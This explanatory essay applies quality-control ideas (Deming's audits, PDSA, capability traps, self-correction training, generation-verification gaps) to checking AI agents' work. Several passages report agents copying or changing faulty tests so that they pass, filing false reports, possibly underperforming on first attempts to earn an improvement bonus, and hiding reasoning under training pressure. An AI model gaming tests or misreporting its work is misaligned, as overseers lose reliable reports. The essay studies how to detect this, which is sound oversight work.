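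Deming showed that an auditor's habits can make her results much less reliable. If one person inspects 51 items, even a slight tendency to judge them all strictly or all leniently (a correlation of 0.04 between her results) triples the variance of the average. That average is then about as precise as one based on 17 verdicts from 17 different people. In a survey of buried gas pipes, Deming and the statistician Morris Hansen therefore had all four inspectors independently examine one hole in every 20. The supervisor could compare their results during the work and retrain anyone who drifted. A developer with several auditors, or several models acting as checkers, can do the same with a small share of the answers.

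Audits alone are a weak deterrent if an agent gains from false reports. Suppose a developer audits 5% of reports and the audits catch 90% of the false ones they examine. The chance of detecting a false report is then 4.5%, so by Baum's condition the penalty would have to be more than 22 times the gain. Reducing the gain is easier. An agent that can finish only when every test passes cannot finish honestly if one of the tests is wrong. It should also be able to finish by reporting a faulty test or a task it couldn't complete, and that report should count as a proper result. Instructions to this effect made the top-ranked agent in DMAIC-Bench stop correctly far more often, although it also stopped more often when it should have continued. Vaid found that adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying by about half in two models, but only from 95% to 81% in Luna.

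For the same reason, it is risky to rate a model, a team or a supplier by the number of faults in its own reports. The company that removed eight of its inspectors would have scored very well on that measure. Ratings should depend on what the outside audit finds, and a fault that the agent reports itself should count against it less than one that the auditor discovers.

The loop should also keep the first draft and the first test results. If it overwrites them, an answer that was right until the agent revised it looks the same as one that was wrong from the start, and nobody can calculate the correction and corruption rates. The first version also shows whether a failing test later passed because the agent fixed the program or because it changed the test instead.

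## Using what the check finds to improve later work

A loop that keeps its first drafts and test results also shows which faults recur. Removing the cause of a fault improves every later answer of the same kind, whereas repairing the fault improves only one. It can be hard to tell whether a change has removed a cause, and Deming taught a four-step cycle for finding out.

### Plan, do, study, act

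In the plan-do-study-act (PDSA) cycle, people plan a change, try it on a small scale, study the result, and then adopt the change, drop it or repeat the cycle with a different version. Moen's *Foundation and History of the PDSA Cycle* traces the idea to Shewhart, who compared mass production with the scientific method in 1939. He likened specifying a product to making a hypothesis, producing it to carrying out an experiment, and inspecting it to testing the hypothesis. Deming taught his own version in Japan in 1950, and Japanese executives turned it into plan-do-check-act (PDCA).

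Deming never accepted PDCA. He warned audiences that the English word "check" means "to hold back", and in a 1990 letter to Moen he called PDCA a "corruption". The choice between "check" and "study" matters because a person who checks a change may ask only whether it worked. To study it, she has to compare the result with what she expected and ask why they differ, which is much easier if she wrote her prediction down first. Moen credits the rule that every plan must include a prediction to a 1991 book he wrote with two colleagues, not to Deming. But the rule fits Deming's view that people can't learn from experience without a theory.

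Suppose the charity's agent gets the total wrong in 24 of 200 expense summaries. The developer thinks most of these errors happen because the agent has no exchange-rate sheet, and predicts that supplying one will cut the errors to about six. She tries it on another 200 summaries and finds 18 errors. Because she predicted about six, she can tell that her theory was wrong, or at least incomplete. If she had only checked whether the number had fallen, she would have called the change a success, though the drop from 24 to 18 could easily be chance. Most of the errors probably have another cause, which she can look for in the 18 faulty summaries. For example, the London files may not say that their amounts are in pounds.

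### How hospitals used the cycle

Health services have adopted PDSA widely, but few published projects follow it closely. *Systematic review of the application of the plan–do–study–act method* (Taylor, McNicholas and colleagues, 2014) found 73 articles on health-care projects that used PDSA or PDCA. Only 47 gave enough detail for a full assessment.

| Feature of the method | Projects that reported it |
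|---|---|
| A series of cycles, each using lessons from the last | 14 of 47 |
| An explicit prediction | 4 of 47 |
| Numerical data at least once a month | 7 of 47 |
| Statistical process control, such as a control chart | 0 of 47 |

Of the 47 projects, 29 reported a single cycle, so they had no chance to use what they learned in a second one. Another project, which the reviewers left out of the 47, reported one "plan", one "do", two "checks" and three "acts". Teams may have made predictions they didn't publish, so the counts are better evidence of how people report the method than of how they use it.

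A later review found better practice in some respects. Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues (2019), in *Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?*, examined 120 projects published in 2015 and 2016. Of the 72 described in enough detail, 57 linked their cycles and 24 used control charts. But only ten tested a change on a small scale before applying it to a whole department, and only three had all four features the reviewers looked for.

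Of the 120 projects, 98% reported an improvement. Journals may prefer to publish successful projects, but how the projects defined success also matters. Fifty set a numerical target in advance, and 32 of them reached it. Of the 70 without a target, 68 reported an improvement. A team that sets no target can count almost any favourable change as success, and so can a developer who changes a prompt and then looks for a number that went up.

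The reviews can't show whether the cycle itself works, because so few projects followed it. *Does quality improvement improve quality* describes the evidence for such programmes in health care as very mixed, with disappointing results from many of the better-designed studies. It suggests that poor use of the methods partly explains this.

### Why organisations repair faults and leave the causes

Even people who know how to remove the cause of a problem often don't get round to it. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) examines two improvement programmes at a US carmaker's electronics division. One cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other was meant to speed up product development, but none of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially changed their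 work.

Their explanation starts with the difference between a defect and its cause. A dull cutting tool makes one bad part after another. Workers can repair each part, but the tool will go on making bad ones until somebody replaces it. Repenning and Sterman give four reasons why people repair the parts anyway:

- Bad parts pile up on the factory floor where everyone can see them, while the cause may be hidden inside a machine.
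- Repair produces a usable part immediately. Looking for the cause takes time away from production, so output may fall before it rises.
- A worker can be fairly sure of repairing a part, but a search for the cause may find nothing.
- The company has already paid for the material and labour in a bad part, and its accounts show what a repair would save. They don't show the value of defects that never happen.

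The neglect of causes can then become permanent, as Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*. When output falls short of the target, managers press for more. Workers first cut their breaks and stay late. When that isn't enough, they skip maintenance and training. Output rises because neglected machines keep running well for a while. Later the machines deteriorate, output falls short again, and workers have even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

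The managers may draw the wrong lesson from the temporary rise. In one of the article's examples, output has to increase by the equivalent of six hours' work per person per week. Workers find two hours by wasting less time and the other four by neglecting improvement. The managers see only the six-hour gain, conclude that the workers had been slacking, and overestimate the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three. When output drops again, they apply more pressure. Workers learn to hide problems, and engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

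This account is plausible and fits both programmes, but Repenning and Sterman built it from those two programmes, which they chose because one was a great success and the other largely a failure. They report seeing the same pattern in almost every organisation they studied, which is some support, though case studies can't show how common the trap is elsewhere. Their simulations show only that the trap follows from their assumptions.

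An agent that repairs its own faults could make their causes even easier to neglect, because people no longer see the faulty work pile up. Suppose a wrong line in a tool's documentation causes errors in 50 reports a week. The agent's check catches 40 of them, and the agent repairs each for $0.50. At $20 a week, nobody has much reason to look for the wrong line, but ten faulty reports still reach users. The developer should therefore count the faults the agent repairs as well as those that escape, and sort them by kind. If the same kind keeps recurring, she can look for its cause.

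### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

When flaws are easy to find, checking can also turn up more of them than people can fix. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers its strongest models to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source programs, and publishes a ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's figures at two dates.

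| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |

Many of the listed findings were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn others, which left 5,276, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers had fixed 217 of these and received reports of another 4,866. Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193.

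The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 reported findings it lists. Neither count includes flaws that Anthropic's partners fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone. Still, far more flaws have been found than fixed by either count.

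Reviewing the findings is a bottleneck too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. According to Poireault, it also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Those maintainers have to find the false alarms as well as make the repairs.

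How much work that is depends on the project. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings were genuine, but Cornelißen explains that this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms reviewed, and that duplicates count as genuine. But the maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 reports described no security flaw and six described minor ones, with nine still undecided. This one project can't show the overall rate, because people have searched cURL's code for flaws for years. It probably has few left, so the same scanner would produce a larger share of false alarms there than in neglected code.

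If a checker reports 50 real faults a week and the team can fix only 20, the backlog grows by 30 a week. A more sensitive checker would only make the backlog grow faster. The developer would do better to confirm each fault before passing it on, put the most harmful first, and group them by cause, since one change may fix many at once.

### Lessons that an agent stores

An agent can try to avoid repeating a mistake by writing a note about it and reading the note later. Reflexion, a 2023 method by Shinn and colleagues, made this idea popular. It added the model's explanation of each failed attempt to the next prompt, usually keeping at most three of these notes.

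The method depended on a signal that the attempt had failed. On questions about facts, the program compared each answer with the answer key. In simulated household tasks, it used a simple rule that stopped an agent after more than 30 actions or when it kept repeating an action with the same result. With this rule and its notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. But the notes did little for an agent shopping on a simulated website, and the researchers stopped the test after four attempts. All of these notes were for retrying the same task, so the results give little evidence of whether a lesson from one task helps with the next.

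A model that is correctly told it failed can still draw the wrong lesson. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 100 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. The program compared each answer with the correct one and allowed up to five attempts. The model wrote its notes freely in one version, while in the other it had to pick one of five error types and write a rule for avoiding it. It classified 96 of its 100 first failures as formatting errors, and on 58 questions it made the same formatting error in every attempt.

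The model answered 50 questions correctly with free notes and 38 with the fixed categories, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the diagnoses may have been right, because small differences in wording could make an answer fail. But the diagnoses also diverted the model from worse errors. In one case, it detected only on its last attempt that it had been reading the wrong part of the text.

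Wrong lessons can do more damage when an agent applies them to new tasks. In 2025 Zidi Xiong and colleagues studied agents that look up records of similar past tasks before they start. The more closely a new task resembled an old one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, even when the old output was wrong, so errors spread from task to task. Storing only records that had passed a strict check, and deleting those that later led to poor results, raised the success rate by an average of ten percentage points compared with keeping everything. Errors spread in a similar way in 2026, when a weak check let fake proofs into a shared library and DeepMind's agents copied them.

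Agents can also lose good lessons when they rewrite their notes. In an example Qizheng Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, a model rewrote all its notes after each task. When the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (pieces of words), accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had scored without notes. The researchers' own method adds and edits short separate entries, so one bad rewrite can't erase everything. They found that even this method could lower accuracy when the agent had no reliable feedback about which attempts had succeeded.

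A lesson the agent has stored can become false. The charity's agent might store the rule "read London's dates with the day first", which would be right until the London office changed its software. Following an outdated lesson could then introduce errors, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where a model that received an out-of-date failure report changed a correct program back to the faulty version. There is little direct evidence on how quickly stored lessons go out of date in real projects.

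The developer can test each lesson using PDSA. She records the failure it came from, the tools and files it applies to, and the fault she expects it to prevent. Then she runs new tasks with and without the lesson, including some that the agent already gets right, because a lesson that prevents one fault may cause others. If the lesson doesn't help, she deletes it.

### Training a model to correct itself

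Unlike a lesson in a prompt, training changes the model itself, and so how it answers every prompt. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two problems with training a model to correct itself by having it imitate examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one. The model learned to correct the mistakes in the examples, which differed from the ones it made itself after training. It also tended to give its best answer first and then barely change it, because this scored well in training.

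Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), has the model make two attempts at each problem during training, and a program marks both against an answer key. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a right second attempt, with a penalty if its first attempts drift away from what it would originally have written. It therefore has to learn to improve on its usual first answers. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

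r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 points, keeping a right answer earns 1, leaving a wrong answer wrong earns nothing, and spoiling a right answer costs 2. Trivial edits therefore earn much less than real corrections.

The table shows how Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, did on 500 competition mathematics problems. The counts follow from the percentages Kumar and colleagues published.

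| | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 263 (52.6%) | 300 (60.0%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 23 of 237 (9.7%) | 29 of 200 (14.5%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 79 of 263 (30.0%) | 7 of 300 (2.3%) |
| Second attempt right | 207 (41.4%) | 322 (64.4%) |

Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Before training, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, a net loss of 56 right answers. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points, a net gain of 22. Of the 78-answer difference, 72 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only six from correcting more wrong answers, so the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. The untrained model may have changed so many right answers because the instruction for the second attempt suggested that there might be an error.

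A bonus for improvement might also teach a model to get the first attempt wrong on purpose. There is no sign of that here, since first attempts became more accurate. Developers using such a bonus should still monitor first attempts separately, because training can also reward concealment, as it did when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning.

Later work trained models to check their answers within a single response. In 2025 Ruotian Ma and colleagues introduced S²R, which first trains a model on about 3,100 examples of solving a problem, checking the solution and trying again if the check fails. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct final answers or correct individual steps, including the checks. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 51.0% to 81.6%. This gain includes any improvement in the model's first answers, so it doesn't measure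 self-correction alone.

*First Try Matters*, the study in which most reflections merely confirmed the first answer, suggests why this distinction matters. When the researchers trained models on examples with more reflection, the models' first answers became more accurate, but their ability to correct wrong answers improved little. Stopping models once they had produced a plausible answer cut the text they generated by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by no more than 2.9 points.

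This resembles the problem that SCoRe was designed to prevent, in which the model gives the best first answer it can and then barely revises it. It may not be a problem for users, since an answer that is right the first time is better than one that needs correcting. But it makes the higher scores of reasoning models weak evidence that their final checks catch errors. Some useful checking may also happen before the first answer, and a count of later reflections would not include it.

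### What a model can learn from its own approval

SCoRe needed an answer key, and most real tasks don't have one. A model could instead generate many answers, judge them itself, and train on the ones it approves. This can work only if the model is better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Sudoku is the usual example, because filling in the grid can take an hour and checking it takes a minute.

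Yuda Song and colleagues (2024) measured the gap by how much accuracy improves when a model filters its own answers. With p for the share of answers that are right, m for the model's miss rate and f for its false-alarm rate, the share of approved answers that are right is

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m]

Suppose a model checks 1,000 of its own answers, of which 600 are right. If it approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, it keeps 540 right and 120 wrong, so the share that are right rises from 60% to 82%. If it approves 90% of both, it keeps 540 right and 360 wrong, and the share stays at 60%. Training on those answers would teach it nothing about which are right, however many it generated.

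Even the 82% can be misleading. Suppose the model always gets the same 600 questions right and the other 400 wrong. Filtering then removes 280 of the wrong answers but supplies no right ones to replace them, so the approved set looks better mainly because it contains fewer hard questions. The model can learn a better answer to a question only if it sometimes produces one and its verdict favours that answer over the wrong ones.

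Repeating the process brings diminishing returns for a similar reason. The 120 wrong answers that remain after the first round are the ones the model misclassified as correct. If it approves the same kinds of mistake in the second round, filtering will not remove them, and training may make them more common. More rounds of training don't reduce this dependence between maker and checker.

Song and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Gains usually levelled off after two or three rounds. By one measure, the gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model, so larger models had more to gain. There was little or no gap on factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer can't check it by reasoning. These models are two years old and a current model may have a larger gap, but it still can't learn from differences between answers that aren't reflected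 in its verdicts.

Prolonged training on a model's own approval can also make the model much worse. In 2025 Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model whenever its answer matched the most common one among its own attempts. Accuracy rose at first, sometimes about as much as in training with known correct answers. With prolonged training, the model learned to make its attempts agree whether or not they were right, and its accuracy collapsed. The reward stayed high, so the developer would have needed to grade a sample of answers for correctness to notice.

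Outside feedback removes this limit, because the judgment no longer comes from the model. A proof checker can reject an argument the model judged valid, and a program can fail a test the model predicted it would pass. Training on this feedback still can't teach anything the test doesn't measure, and if the test is wrong, the model will learn to pass it anyway.

### What helps human inspectors learn

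Human inspectors can learn from feedback too, as they seem to have done at the glass factory where faster results halved the misses. An inspector can't learn which faults she missed from her own list, so someone else has to find them and tell her. In this respect, her feedback is more like SCoRe's answer key than a model's approval of its own work.

Feedback doesn't always help people, however. In 1996 Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 comparisons from studies of many tasks. Feedback improved performance on average, but in more than a third of the comparisons it made performance worse. An inspector needs to know what she got wrong, because hearing only that she missed too many faults might lead her to reject more items, good and bad.

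Feedback needs to be fast to limit the damage from a fault. Repenning and Sterman describe how large stocks of half-finished parts delayed feedback in the carmaker's electronics plants, so a machine could make many bad parts before the next station found the first one. If a machine makes 400 parts a day and the next station is five days behind, it can produce 2,000 bad parts before anyone notices. A developer who audits her agent once a month has the same problem. At 200 answers a day, a fault that appears just after an audit can affect about 6,000 answers before the next audit.

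Unlike a human inspector, a model won't remember a correction in a new session unless the developer adds the lesson to its instructions, stored notes or training. Feedback can also change how readily the model reports a fault. In the experiments with rare targets, feedback that mostly confirmed there was nothing to find made people more reluctant to report anything. A checker whose notes consist almost entirely of passed work might become too lenient in the same way. The developer can test this by giving the checker the same planted faults and sound answers with and without those notes.
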